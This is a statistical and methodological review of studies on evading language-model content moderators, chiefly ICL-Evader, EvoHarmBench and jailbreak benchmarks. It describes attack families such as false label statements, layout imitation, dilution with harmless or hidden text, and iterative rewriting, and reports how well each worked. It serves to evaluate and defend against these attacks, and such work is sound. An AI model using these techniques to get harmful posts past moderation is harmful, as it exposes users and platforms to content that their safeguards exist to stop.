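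On Bluesky posts, however, Majumdar and colleagues found that choosing the most similar examples made models flag too many posts, and that examples typical of each kind of violation worked better. The mix of examples in their prompts may explain why their result differs from that of Wu and colleagues, who searched a collection with equal numbers of illicit and benign texts. Majumdar and colleagues supplied ten similar posts for every type of violation but only ten safe posts in total, which they had not chosen for similarity, so the examples closest to a harmless post were nearly always violations.

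Similarity search also complicates an evasion test, because altering a post can change which demonstrations the search returns. The drop in recall then reflects both the altered post and the new demonstrations. Researchers can separate the two effects by running the altered posts again with the demonstrations chosen for the originals.

Overlap between the demonstrations and the test texts could also inflate the clean score. Wu and colleagues placed an exact copy of each test text, with its correct label, among as many as 127 unrelated demonstrations, and Mistral, Llama and Phi-3-small still labelled almost every text correctly. If duplicates inflate the clean score, an alteration that breaks the match will appear more damaging than it would be on a new post.

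Reordering the same demonstrations also affects the result. When Wu and colleagues repeatedly shuffled eight demonstrations, Mistral's F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.048, so two orderings could easily differ by 0.05. The standard deviation fell to 0.015 with 16 demonstrations and 0.006 with 64. Placing the illicit demonstrations last, nearest the new text, produced many more false positives, while ending with the benign ones reduced false positives but risked missing more illicit texts.

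He and colleagues report each clean score as a single figure, with no range over repeated draws. With 32 demonstrations, their order probably changes the score by around one percentage point. That is small next to a recall drop of 50 points or more, but it could change which of two settings scores higher when they are only a point apart.

### Label names and answers that are not labels

When Wu and colleagues replaced "benign" and "illicit" with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, the result was similar to swapping the two labels. Mistral did poorly with few demonstrations, but with 32 or more it did about as well as with the real words, or slightly better. In the 13-category task, meaningful names such as "gambling" worked much better than arbitrary symbols at every number of demonstrations.

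Arbitrary labels still show which examples belong together. Removing the labels takes away that information, and doing so raised the false positive rate from 8% to 42%. With 32 unlabelled demonstrations, Mistral performed worse than with none and seemed to default to calling most inputs illicit.

The researchers must then turn the model's output into a label. He et al. set the temperature to 0, so that the model favours its most probable output instead of drawing at random, and compare the probabilities of the permitted labels. Other researchers let the model write an answer and look for a label in it, but the answer may be a refusal, an explanation or a category that was not on the list. Wu et al. dropped Google's small Gemma model from their study because up to 58.94% of its answers were not valid labels. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the remaining scores cover only models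 that could follow the format.

How a study counts invalid answers can make the measured drop in performance several times larger or smaller. In an invented set of 100 toxic posts, the classifier flags 80 of the clean versions, passes 10 and gives no valid label for 10. It flags 40 of the altered versions, passes 20 and gives no valid label for 40.

| Treatment of an invalid answer | Clean recall | Recall after alteration | Recall drop |
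|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a miss | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Left out of the calculation | 89% | 67% | 22 points |
| Goes to a human, who catches the post | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

He et al. used the rule in the first row, though they seldom needed it. A study that relies on written answers needs to report how many were invalid both before and after the alteration.

Adjusting a prompt until the model always answers is also risky. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested language models on guessing people's gender and ethnicity from their names. With the original prompt, one model gave a usable gender for only 8% of 200 Chinese names, and 94% of those answers were correct. A reworded prompt produced a usable answer for every name, but only 55% were correct. The original prompt looks far better unless unanswered names are counted as errors, in which case it looks far worse. Reporting both the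 share answered and the accuracy on those answers avoids this problem.

### How strict the instruction is

The instructions in a prompt can make a classifier more or less likely to flag a post. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian and colleagues gave the models a separate prompt for each of five types of violation. Every prompt included an instruction to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient. The advertising prompt added that a vague invitation to get in touch counted as a violation only if it included an identifiable way to do so.

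A platform has good reason to write such rules, because wrongly removing posts annoys users. A model that follows them will flag fewer harmless posts but also miss more harmful ones. EvoHarmBench contains no harmless posts, so it measures the increase in misses but not the reduction in false alarms. The leading models missed between 32% and 43% of its harmful posts before any further rewriting, and some of those misses may have come from following the instruction correctly.

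Jian and colleagues reply that leniency alone cannot explain why the models missed more posts after rewriting, since the prompts stayed the same. That is true, but an instruction to pass unclear cases could still make each rewrite more effective, because rewriting disguises a post by making the evidence less clear. Repeating the test with a stricter prompt, and with harmless posts included, would show how much of the increase in missed posts depends on the instruction.

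Majumdar and colleagues found that models flagged the most posts when their prompt contained only short descriptions of the labels. Adding the policy's detailed rules, which include exceptions, roughly halved the share of posts flagged. Replacing the full policy with typical examples raised the recall of Google's Gemma 4 on randomly chosen posts from 67% to 92%, but lowered its precision from 42% to 31%. In an evasion test, recall could therefore fall by up to 25 points more with the examples than with the full policy. These recall figures come from only about 27 unsafe posts, so each post changes recall by nearly four points.

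The instruction also determines what the classifier detects. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 with separate criteria on the same 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, one of the sources of the Jigsaw data. The model caught 94% of the target comments with an accuracy of 63% when judging by offensive wording, and 33% with an accuracy of 91% when judging by the author's harmful intent.

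The correct labels changed with the criterion, so the two recall figures cover different sets of comments. Zhang and colleagues also derived those labels from another language model's ratings, which agreed only moderately with existing human labels. Still, a recall figure for "toxicity" is hard to interpret without the definition in the prompt. ICL-Evader's instruction mentions hate speech, harassment and offensive remarks, which seems narrower than Jigsaw's definition. Llama may have missed some milder comments because the instruction did not clearly include them.

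Researchers can also adjust strictness without changing the prompt. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, calculated the probability of the "unsafe" label from the model's raw scores, z, for the two permitted answers:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The classifier flags a text if this probability is at least a chosen threshold, t. Choosing the more probable of two labels, as He and colleagues do, is the same as setting t to 0.5. The classifier would not flag a text with a probability of 0.40 at that threshold, but would flag it if t were 0.35. Lowering t can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate both rise or stay the same.

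A classifier can perform better at one level of strictness than at another, even when its threshold is adjusted for each. Ding and colleagues tested moderation models on requests to chatbots and on chatbots' replies, using strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm. They chose a threshold for each definition on separate data. The F1 score of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on requests still fell by 19.2% between the strict definition and the loose one. GPT-5, which received written criteria instead of a threshold, varied by more than 8%.

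### What to fix and publish

Someone repeating an evasion study needs enough detail to obtain the same clean score before trying any alteration. The researchers should keep these things the same for the clean and altered texts, and publish them:

- the exact model version, including whether it is instruction-tuned and, for an online service, the release and the dates of use
- the complete prompt, with the policy, label names and formatting
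- the demonstrations in order, or the collection, search method and random seeds that produced them
- the temperature, the method of reading a label from the output, and any threshold
- the rule for invalid answers and the number of them in each class
- the test texts, with counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes
- the spread of scores over several draws and orderings of the demonstrations

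Evaluators should also choose the settings on texts not used for the final score. He et al. tried 27 combinations of model and number of demonstrations. They describe only two portions of data, one for demonstrations and one for evaluation, so they probably chose the best combination using the evaluation texts. The best of 27 scores is probably partly due to luck, which would make the clean baseline slightly too high.

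ICL-Evader meets much of this standard. It releases its code and evaluation data, prints its prompts, describes how answers were read and counted, and names the DeepSeek release used. It doesn't state how many demonstrations DeepSeek received or give the range of scores over repeated draws, and these are the main uncertainties about the baseline.

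## How the loss is calculated, and what the headline figures say

Suppose researchers run a classifier on 500 toxic texts, first clean and then altered. It catches 442 of the clean versions. On the altered versions, it misses 40 of those 442 but catches 15 of the 58 it had missed.

| | Caught when altered | Missed when altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught when clean | a = 402 | b = 40 (lost) | 442 |
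| Missed when clean | c = 15 (gained) | d = 43 | 58 |
| Total | 417 | 83 | n = 500 |

Researchers turn these counts into a single figure in several ways.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall drop | (b − c) / n | 25 / 500 = 5.0 points |
| Relative recall drop | (b − c) / (a + b) | 25 / 442 = 5.7% |
| Flip rate | b / (a + b) | 40 / 442 = 9.0% |
| Miss rate after attack | (b + d) / n | 83 / 500 = 16.6% |
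| Accuracy after attack | (a + c + k) / (n + h) | (417 + 462) / 1,000 = 87.9% |

In the last row, h is the number of harmless texts in the test and k is the number that the classifier correctly passes. In the example, h is 500 and k is 462. All five measures assume that the altered texts are still toxic, which researchers have to check separately.

He and colleagues call the recall drop the "attack success rate" and define it as recall on the clean texts minus recall on the altered ones. This is the formula in the first row, because (a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n. By this definition, the attack success rate in the example is 5%, although 16.6% of the altered texts got through.

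The recall drop is a net figure, so the 15 texts gained cancel out 15 of the 40 lost. If the classifier gains more texts than it loses, the drop is negative. This can happen when an alteration makes a borderline text look suspicious, or makes the classifier more likely to flag any text. He and colleagues report one negative drop, of −2.57 points, for sentiment texts diluted with harmless material and given to a defended classifier. With 428 negative-sentiment sentences in the test, that would mean the classifier caught 11 more after the alteration than before.

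### Net losses and gross losses

Many researchers report the flip rate instead. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process sound, video and text together, uses this rate and leaves out inputs the model got wrong before the attack, so that ordinary errors do not inflate the attack's score. He et al. object that this rule excludes many test texts when a classifier performs poorly, so the result may not reflect how useful the attack is.

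The two concerns conflict less than they seem to. Ordinary errors inflate the miss rate after attack, which includes the 43 texts that the classifier missed both before and after the attack, but the subtraction removes them from the recall drop. Leaving out texts that the classifier already missed hides no successful evasion, since an attacker gains nothing by altering a post that would have got through anyway. The flip rate differs from the relative recall drop only because it ignores the 15 texts that the classifier caught only after they were altered.

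Whether backfires matter depends on the attacker. An attacker who can't tell which posts the classifier would catch has to alter all of them, and some that would have got through will be blocked as a result. The recall drop measures this attacker's net gain. The flip rate is more informative for an attacker who alters a post only after the platform has blocked it, since that attacker loses nothing from backfires.

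Even "recall drop" can mean two things. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested language models that look for security flaws in code. They altered only the samples that a detector had caught, and divided the number it then missed by the number of all flawed samples. This figure, b/n, can never be negative, and in the example it would be 8.0 points instead of 5.0. They also count an unusable answer as a detection, whereas He and colleagues count it as a miss.

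### ICL-Evader's results

For each manipulation, He et al. tried many settings on the Llama 3.1 8B classifier, chose one that did best or nearly best, and also applied it to DeepSeek V3.1. The table gives the recall drop in percentage points, followed by the relative drop.

| Family | Task | Llama: drop | Llama: relative drop | DeepSeek: drop | DeepSeek: relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False label statements | Sentiment | 95.3 | 100% | 19.6 | 20.0% |
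| | Toxicity | 69.2 | 78.3% | 8.0 | 9.5% |
| | Illicit promotion | 78.9 | 82.5% | 60.2 | 80.4% |
| Layout imitation | Sentiment | 95.3 | 100% | 87.9 | 89.7% |
| | Toxicity | 88.4 | 100% | 82.2 | 97.9% |
| | Illicit promotion | 95.7 | 100% | 74.8 | 100% |
| Dilution with harmless text | Sentiment | 95.3 | 100% | 97.9 | 100% |
| | Toxicity | 83.2 | 94.1% | 40.8 | 48.6% |
| | Illicit promotion | 47.9 | 50.1% | 14.5 | 19.3% |

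The abstract's headline figure, "up to 95.3%", is Llama's recall drop on sentiment. The largest drop on toxicity is 88.4 points, and the largest on illicit promotion is 95.7 points for Llama. Each figure equals Llama's recall on the clean texts for that task, so Llama caught none of the target-class texts after the alteration. The headline figure understates how complete the failure was, and it isn't the largest in the paper, since DeepSeek lost 97.9 points on sentiment.

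All three families have the same score for Llama on sentiment because each reduced recall to zero, so the figures cannot show which family is strongest on that task. To rank them, researchers would need a harder test, such as one that limits how much text an attacker can add.

The four older methods that alter individual words or characters produced drops of at most 8 points on toxicity, 10 on illicit promotion and 12 on sentiment. The introduction to *ICL-Evader* slightly understates these results when it says that such methods fail to exceed a few percent, but they are still much smaller than the drops from the new manipulations. The older methods were also at a disadvantage here, because they normally rely on testing each change against the target classifier, and He and colleagues let them use only a stand-in model.

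The figures for false label statements vary within the paper. In the experiments on defences, the undefended Llama classifier loses 62.2 points on toxicity and 95.5 on illicit promotion, compared with 69.2 and 78.9 in the table above. He and colleagues probably used different settings in the two experiments. The discrepancy for illicit promotion is 16.6 points, almost as large as the 18.7-point gap between Llama and DeepSeek in the same row of the table.

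### Total failure can produce different scores

Layout imitation reduced both models' recall on illicit promotion to zero, but this counts as a drop of 95.7 points for Llama and only 74.8 for DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's recall on clean texts was lower. Dilution also reduced both models' recall on sentiment to zero, but here DeepSeek looks less robust, with a drop 2.6 points larger than Llama's, because its recall on clean texts was higher.

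The same problem affects partial failures. False label statements lower Llama's recall on illicit promotion by 78.9 points and DeepSeek's by 60.2. Subtracting these drops from each model's clean recall shows that Llama catches 16.8% of the altered texts and DeepSeek 14.6%. DeepSeek would therefore miss slightly more of these advertisements, even though its recall drops less.

He and colleagues introduced the relative recall drop to deal with this limitation. When recall falls to zero, the relative drop is 100% for both models, whatever their clean recall was. For the false label statements, it is 82.5% and 80.4%. The relative drop should not replace the clean score, because a classifier that catches 10 of 100 toxic posts before the attack and 9 afterwards would be useless to a moderator but has a relative drop of only 10%.

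Sun and colleagues' results for code detectors show how much the measures can differ. The researchers counted a flaw as hidden if at least one of five kinds of alteration got it past the detector.

| Detector | Clean recall | Recall drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 30.9 points | 99.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 32.4 points | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 40.0 points | 87.0% |
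| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 86.9 points | 87.7% |

Llama and GPT-5-mini have nearly the same recall drop, but Llama lost almost all of its original detections, while GPT-5-mini kept more than half. GPT-4o and StarCoder2 have almost the same flip rate, but StarCoder2's recall drop is more than twice as large because it initially flagged nearly every flawed sample. The detectors can therefore rank very differently depending on which column is used.

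Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, warn that a low attack success rate is misleading if the model already performed poorly before the attack. For this reason, they left generative models such as Llama 3 8B out of their benchmark after finding them less accurate on clean texts than smaller models trained for classification. This concern applies less to He and colleagues' classifier, which labelled 94.6% of the clean sentiment sentences correctly. The fine-tuned models in Wang and Lin's benchmark scored between 91.5% and 95.2% on sentences from the same collection.

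### What happens to accuracy

Someone could easily take a 95.3% attack success rate to mean that accuracy fell by 95.3 points. But evasion leaves the results for harmless texts unchanged. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts,

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

On clean text, Llama's recall on toxicity was 0.884 and its false positive rate was 0.076, so it classified 0.924 of non-toxic texts correctly. Half the test texts are toxic, so its accuracy was (0.884 + 0.924) / 2 = 90.4%. Once recall falls to zero, accuracy is (0 + 0.924) / 2 = 46.2%. The loss of 44.2 points is half the 88.4-point drop in recall. On most platforms, toxic texts make up a much smaller share, so accuracy would fall by less.

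With 500 texts in each class, the classifier's 46.2% accuracy would come entirely from harmless texts it left unflagged. It would flag the other 38 harmless texts and miss every toxic one.

Studies that alter both classes can report much lower accuracy. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, one attack reduced an undefended BERT model's accuracy on sentiment from 91.5% to 6.6%. The attack must have changed both positive and negative sentences, because correct answers on an untouched half would have kept accuracy at around 45%. An accuracy of 6.6% in that test and 46.2% in an evasion test could both mean that the attack succeeded almost every time.

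### Do the results carry over to another model?

He and colleagues argue that their manipulations work across model designs and sizes. Llama uses all its weights for every word, while the much larger DeepSeek uses only some of its own. If both are equally vulnerable, the weakness probably comes from the prompt method rather than from one model.

Layout imitation reduced DeepSeek's recall by a relative 97.9% on toxicity, 100% on illicit promotion and 89.7% on sentiment. It was least effective on sentiment, where DeepSeek still caught about 10% of the altered texts.

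He and colleagues also describe DeepSeek's results on false label statements as "generally consistent" with Llama's, but this is true only of illicit promotion, where the relative drops were 80.4% and 82.5%. On toxicity, Llama lost 69.2 points of recall and DeepSeek lost 8.0, so after the alteration Llama caught 19.2% of toxic texts and DeepSeek 76.0%. On sentiment, Llama lost all 95.3 points of its recall and DeepSeek lost 19.6.

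Dilution made both models fail completely on sentiment. On toxicity, DeepSeek lost about half its recall and Llama lost nearly all of its recall. On illicit promotion, DeepSeek lost about a fifth and Llama half. He et al. call the attack robust and transferable, which seems fair for sentiment but overstated for the other two tasks.

DeepSeek's smaller losses do not prove that larger models resist these manipulations. He and colleagues chose the settings using Llama, and settings chosen for DeepSeek might have done more damage. They may also have run DeepSeek without demonstrations, in which case either the prompt or the model could explain the results. Running DeepSeek with the same 32 demonstrations as Llama would separate these explanations. Comparing only two models also cannot show whether resistance grows steadily with a model's ability or depends on how a particular company trained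 it.

### How much could be chance

The roughly 500 toxic texts in ICL-Evader's test are a sample of all the toxic texts that people might write. Another sample would give slightly different results. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a proportion p measured on n items:

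p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A recall of 88.4% on 500 texts has a margin of error of ±2.8 points, so the range is about 85.6% to 91.2%. The margin is widest at a recall of 50%, where it would be ±4.4 points.

The formula breaks down when recall is zero. It then gives 0% ± 0, as if 500 texts could prove that a classifier would never catch an altered text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, uses the Wilson interval because several of its rates are near 0 or 1. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

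(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a classifier catches none of 500 texts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to z²/(n + z²), which is about 0.8%. Llama's true recall on toxic texts altered in the same way is therefore probably below 1%. For the clean recall of 88.4%, the interval is 85.3% to 90.9%, close to what the simpler formula gives.

The choice of method matters more with smaller samples. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the simple formula when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. ICL-Evader's totals are large enough, but dividing the toxic comments by severity or the advertisements by category could leave groups of 50 or fewer. If a classifier caught 25 of 50 texts, the 95% interval would be about 37% to 63%.

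He and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. These are unnecessary for the largest results, because chance cannot explain a fall from 442 texts caught to none. Sampling error matters more for the smaller results, such as DeepSeek's 8.0-point drop on toxicity, the older methods' drops of 8 to 12 points, and differences of a few points between two attacks or two defences.

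#### What an interval leaves out

These formulas assume that the texts are independent. Miller shows that intervals can be much too narrow when items come in related groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Advertisements may have the same problem, since one seller can post dozens of near-copies. If a classifier misses one copy, it will probably miss the others, so 560 illicit texts from a few sellers would provide less evidence than 560 from different sellers.

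The interval also applies to only one version of the attack on one prompt. Sun and colleagues repeated one of their attacks three times, developing it with different examples each time. The flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 31.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. That detector had correctly flagged about 1,550 flawed samples, so sampling error alone would give an interval of about ± 2.3 points. Most of the uncertainty came from how the attack was developed, which a confidence interval from a single run cannot reflect.

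He and colleagues compare label probabilities, so random variation in the model's wording cannot change the classification. However, they do not report how much the drops in recall vary with the randomly chosen demonstrations or with the harmless text used for dilution.

### Testing a before-and-after difference

In the example at the start of this section, recall falls from 88.4% to 83.4%. The 95% interval for clean recall is 85.6% to 91.2%, and the same formula gives 80.1% to 86.7% for the altered texts. The clean and altered texts are two versions of the same 500 texts, so a text that is easy to classify when clean will often be easy to classify when altered. A paired analysis takes this into account. Comparing the two intervals treats the texts as unrelated samples, so the overlap between the intervals doesn't show that the drop could easily be chance.

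*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares models' answers before and after extra training, calculates the standard error of such a difference from the number of answers that changed in each direction. In the notation used here, it is

SE = √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 40 texts lost and 15 gained, the paired standard error is √(55 − 625/500) / 500, or about 1.47 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a recall drop of 5.0 ± 2.9 points, or 2.1 to 7.9. Treating the texts as unrelated samples would give 5.0 ± 4.3. The paired standard error is about two thirds of the unpaired one here. In the language study, it ranged from 18% to 91% of the unpaired one, depending on the model.

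McNemar's test asks whether the alteration had any net effect at all. It uses only the 55 texts whose outcome changed. The 402 texts caught both times and the 43 missed both times carry no information about a difference, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains. If the alteration had no net effect, each of the 55 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

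χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|40 − 15| − 1)² / 55 = 576 / 55 = 10.5

The p-value is about 0.001, which means that if the alteration had no net effect, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur about once in 1,000 tests. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

When few outcomes change, researchers can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does when comparing two models of Yiddish. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software package for comparing evaluation results, uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 outcomes change and the formula above otherwise.

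The size of the drop alone does not determine the result of the test. Each of these outcomes would reduce recall from 88.4% to 83.4%:

| Lost | Gained | Recall drop, with 95% interval | Flip rate | McNemar χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 5.0 ± 1.9 points | 5.7% | 23.0 | below 0.001 |
| 40 | 15 | 5.0 ± 2.9 points | 9.0% | 10.5 | about 0.001 |
| 83 | 58 | 5.0 ± 4.6 points | 18.8% | 4.1 | about 0.04 |

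In the first row, every change in outcome helps the attacker. In the last row, the alteration changes the outcome for more than a quarter of the texts, but so many of those changes hurt the attacker that the net gain is barely distinguishable from chance. Readers cannot tell these cases apart when a paper reports only clean and altered recall.

*ICL-Evader* reports only totals, which give a range for the flip rate rather than an exact value. On toxicity, DeepSeek caught about 420 of 500 unmodified texts, and 40 fewer when false label statements were added. The flip rate would be 9.5% if the classifier missed 40 texts it had caught before and caught no new ones, and 28.6% if it caught all 80 that it had originally missed but missed 120 others. The interval for the 8.0-point drop would be ± 2.4 points in the first case and ± 5.5 in the second. Neither interval includes zero, so the drop is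 unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

A researcher who runs many such tests will find some significant differences by luck. Comparing Llama with DeepSeek on every family and task would take nine tests, and at the usual threshold the chance of at least one false positive could be over a third. Chandrahas's package corrects for this by setting a higher bar for significance when there are more comparisons. Chandrahas applied the correction to a published ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant, even though each model had answered about 14,000 questions.

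### When two success rates can be compared

Confidence intervals do not make two studies comparable if the studies measured different things. In the example with 500 toxic texts, a researcher could correctly report an attack success rate of 5.0% (the recall drop), 9.0% (the flip rate) or 16.6% (the miss rate after attack).

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions that attack success rates must meet to support a claim that one system is safer or one attack stronger. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. Their examples are jailbreaks. One published study reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had a single attempt. If every response had a 1% chance of being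 harmful, 392 attempts would produce at least one harmful response 98% of the time. The gap may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than the methods themselves.

Errors in judging success can also distort a comparison. Suppose an attack truly succeeds at a rate α, and an automatic judge recognises a share T of the successes and wrongly counts a share F of the failures. The expected measured rate is then

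Tα + F(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found much larger effects when they judged eight jailbreak methods in three ways. One method ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, according to a check for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, according to a language model that assessed whether the response was specific and convincing. In a separate test, changing the number and arrangement of attempts turned one method's 32-point lead over another into a 50-point deficit.

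Evasion tests largely avoid the problem of judging the output, but their results still depend on the number of attempts. Sun and colleagues count a success if any of five alterations works, whereas each figure in *ICL-Evader* is for a single manipulation. An attacker able to use all three families of manipulation could do at least as well on each task as the best family for that task.

The headline figures of *ICL-Evader* and *EvoHarmBench*, the study of Chinese posts that had escaped moderation, also measure different quantities. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 80.3% for seven leading models after 12 rounds of rewriting. This is the share of all rewritten posts that passed moderation and, according to another language model, still conveyed their harmful meaning. It does not subtract the 32% to 43% of posts that the models missed before the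 rewriting. Subtracting those suggests that the rewriting added roughly 37 to 48 percentage points, which is more comparable to *ICL-Evader*'s recall drops of up to 97.9 points. The comparison is still imperfect because the two studies used different models, texts and languages, and *EvoHarmBench*'s attacker could revise a post after seeing the moderator's decision.

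## Whether the altered text still deserves its label

The success rates in the previous section are based on the assumption that the altered texts still belong to the target class, but an alteration can change a text's class as well as the classifier's prediction. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an automated attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a sentence about a film's acting. The attack software recorded a success because the classifier's label changed from negative to positive, but both labels were correct.

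A changed prediction counts as an evasion only if human readers would still give the altered text its original label, which researchers call label preservation. The text must also remain readable. If a seller disguises an advertisement so heavily that customers cannot tell what is for sale, it will probably get past the classifier, but the seller gains nothing.

An altered text can still deserve its label even if its meaning has changed. For example, a threat softened into an insult is still toxic. The reverse can also happen. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that separates modern English from Shakespearean English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" could change the correct label without changing the meaning.

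### How many successful attacks keep the label

Asthana and colleagues ran 12 published attack methods against three fine-tuned language models. They used six English datasets, three covering sentiment (including SST-2) and three covering abusive comments (including Civil Comments). The attacks produced 1,504,607 altered texts that changed a correct prediction.

The researchers sampled 5,581 of these texts, and five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each one from 1 to 5 for how positive or how toxic it was. An abusive comment or a positive review kept its label if its median rating was above 3, and a negative review kept its label if its median was below 3. By this rule, 81% of the altered texts in the abuse datasets kept their labels, but only 51% of those in the sentiment datasets did.

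A reported success rate can be corrected with a simple multiplication:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of successes that kept their label

The table applies it to three of the attack methods. The reported rates are flip rates, because the attacks started only from correctly classified texts.

| Dataset | Type of attack | Reported success | Labels kept | Corrected success |
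|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Word substitution | 94% | 43% | 40% |
| Civil Comments | Word substitution (same method) | 98% | 80% | 78% |
| IMDB film reviews | Character changes, method A | 88% | 35% | 31% |
| IMDB film reviews | Character changes, method B | 74% | 80% | 59% |

The word-substitution method has almost the same reported success rate on SST-2 and Civil Comments, but its corrected rate is about twice as high on Civil Comments. The correction reverses the ranking of the two character-level methods on the IMDB reviews. Each estimate of the share of labels kept comes from about 90 texts, or 45 for IMDB, so the corrected rates could be off by about 10 points. An error of that size is not enough to explain the 28-point gap between methods A and B.

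The attacks probably did less damage to the sentiment labels than the 51% figure suggests. Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of unaltered texts, so it is unclear how many original labels the workers would have rejected anyway. If the workers had kept only 85% of the labels on untouched reviews, the attacks would account for a fall from 85% to 51%, not from 100%. A negative review with a median rating of exactly 3 also counted as having lost its label, even though the workers had not found it positive overall.

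*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced this word-substitution method, found that altered texts kept their labels far more often. Raters labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered film reviews, and the labels of the two versions agreed 92% of the time. The reviews came from the collection on which SST-2 is based, so the choice of texts is unlikely to explain the gap between 92% and 43%. The rating task may explain some of it, because these raters apparently had to choose a class, whereas a five-point scale has a neutral middle. The attack also targeted an older kind of classifier, which may have been easier to fool with small changes.

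Morris and colleagues asked raters a stricter question about the same method, which was whether they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. The average rating was 3.28, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". A second method averaged 2.70, although in its inventors' study volunteers had given the altered texts the original label 92.3% of the time. Morris and colleagues advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. When they used human ratings to set tighter limits on the first method's substitutions, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

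*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses "real ASR" (rASR) for an attack success rate corrected by human raters. He et al. also use rASR, but for the relative recall drop, which involves no human judgement.

These percentages do not apply to ICL-Evader, because it leaves the original wording in place and adds material around it, whereas the older methods change words or characters inside the text. Whether the label is still correct depends on how the added material affects a reader's view of the whole text.

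### Some labels depend on one part of a text, others on the whole

A comment with nine friendly sentences and one threat is still a toxic comment, and an advertisement for forged passports is still illicit however much harmless text surrounds it. There are exceptions, such as a comment that quotes an insult to condemn it. Sentiment, by contrast, usually belongs to the text as a whole. If a reviewer dislikes the soundtrack but praises everything else, most readers would call the review positive.

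ICL-Evader's dilution test surrounds each target text with harmless texts from the same task. For sentiment, it places a negative sentence among many positive ones. The resulting text is mostly positive, so a classifier that labels it "positive" may be right.

The results for DeepSeek V3.1 fit this explanation. Dilution lowered its recall by 97.9 points on sentiment, 40.8 on toxicity and 14.5 on illicit promotion. The prompts differ in the same way as the tasks. Under the toxicity prompt, the model must decide whether a text contains toxic language, whereas under the sentiment prompt it must identify the sentiment of the text. A model that follows the sentiment prompt literally should weigh the whole text.

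This explanation is an inference that He and colleagues do not offer. They interpret the results on all three tasks as a weakness of language models, which let a large amount of harmless text outweigh a small amount of harmful text. Other differences between the tasks could have produced the same order. For example, the illicit-promotion texts are in several languages, and He and colleagues formatted the text they added to these to hide it from readers, whereas the text added in the sentiment and toxicity tests stayed visible. The definition of the label also cannot account for every loss. Llama lost 83.2 points of recall on toxicity, where one toxic passage should have been enough for it to flag the text.

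If the added text were invisible to readers, they would see only the negative sentence, and the negative label would clearly still be correct. In a separate comparison using Llama, He and colleagues found that hiding the added text did not weaken the attack. Dilution could therefore genuinely evade sentiment classifiers too, at least on a platform that displays the formatting as intended.

Researchers could test this inference by asking people to judge the overall sentiment of the diluted reviews. They could also instruct the classifier to flag any text containing a negative statement. If DeepSeek's recall then recovered, most of the original drop would have come from how the task was defined.

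The other two families of manipulation are less likely to change the label. An insult with an assurance that it is harmless is still an insult. Layout imitation also adds harmless text, but less of it, so a negative review might become mixed rather than positive. Llama detected none of the toxic or illicit texts altered in this way, so removing any that had lost their labels would not raise its recall.

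#### What ICL-Evader offers in place of human ratings

He and colleagues ran no human study of their altered texts, but they suggest one as future work to find out whether users or moderators would notice the manipulations. Such a study would not test whether the texts keep their labels, since a moderator may notice something odd about a post and still call it toxic.

He and colleagues respond to the concern that added text makes a post harder to read. For layout imitation, they argue that putting the original text first preserves its meaning because users concentrate on the beginning of a post. For dilution, they argue that formatting can hide the added text or make the original stand out. Both arguments are plausible, but He and colleagues tested neither on readers. Their main dilution figures for sentiment and toxicity also come from texts without this formatting.

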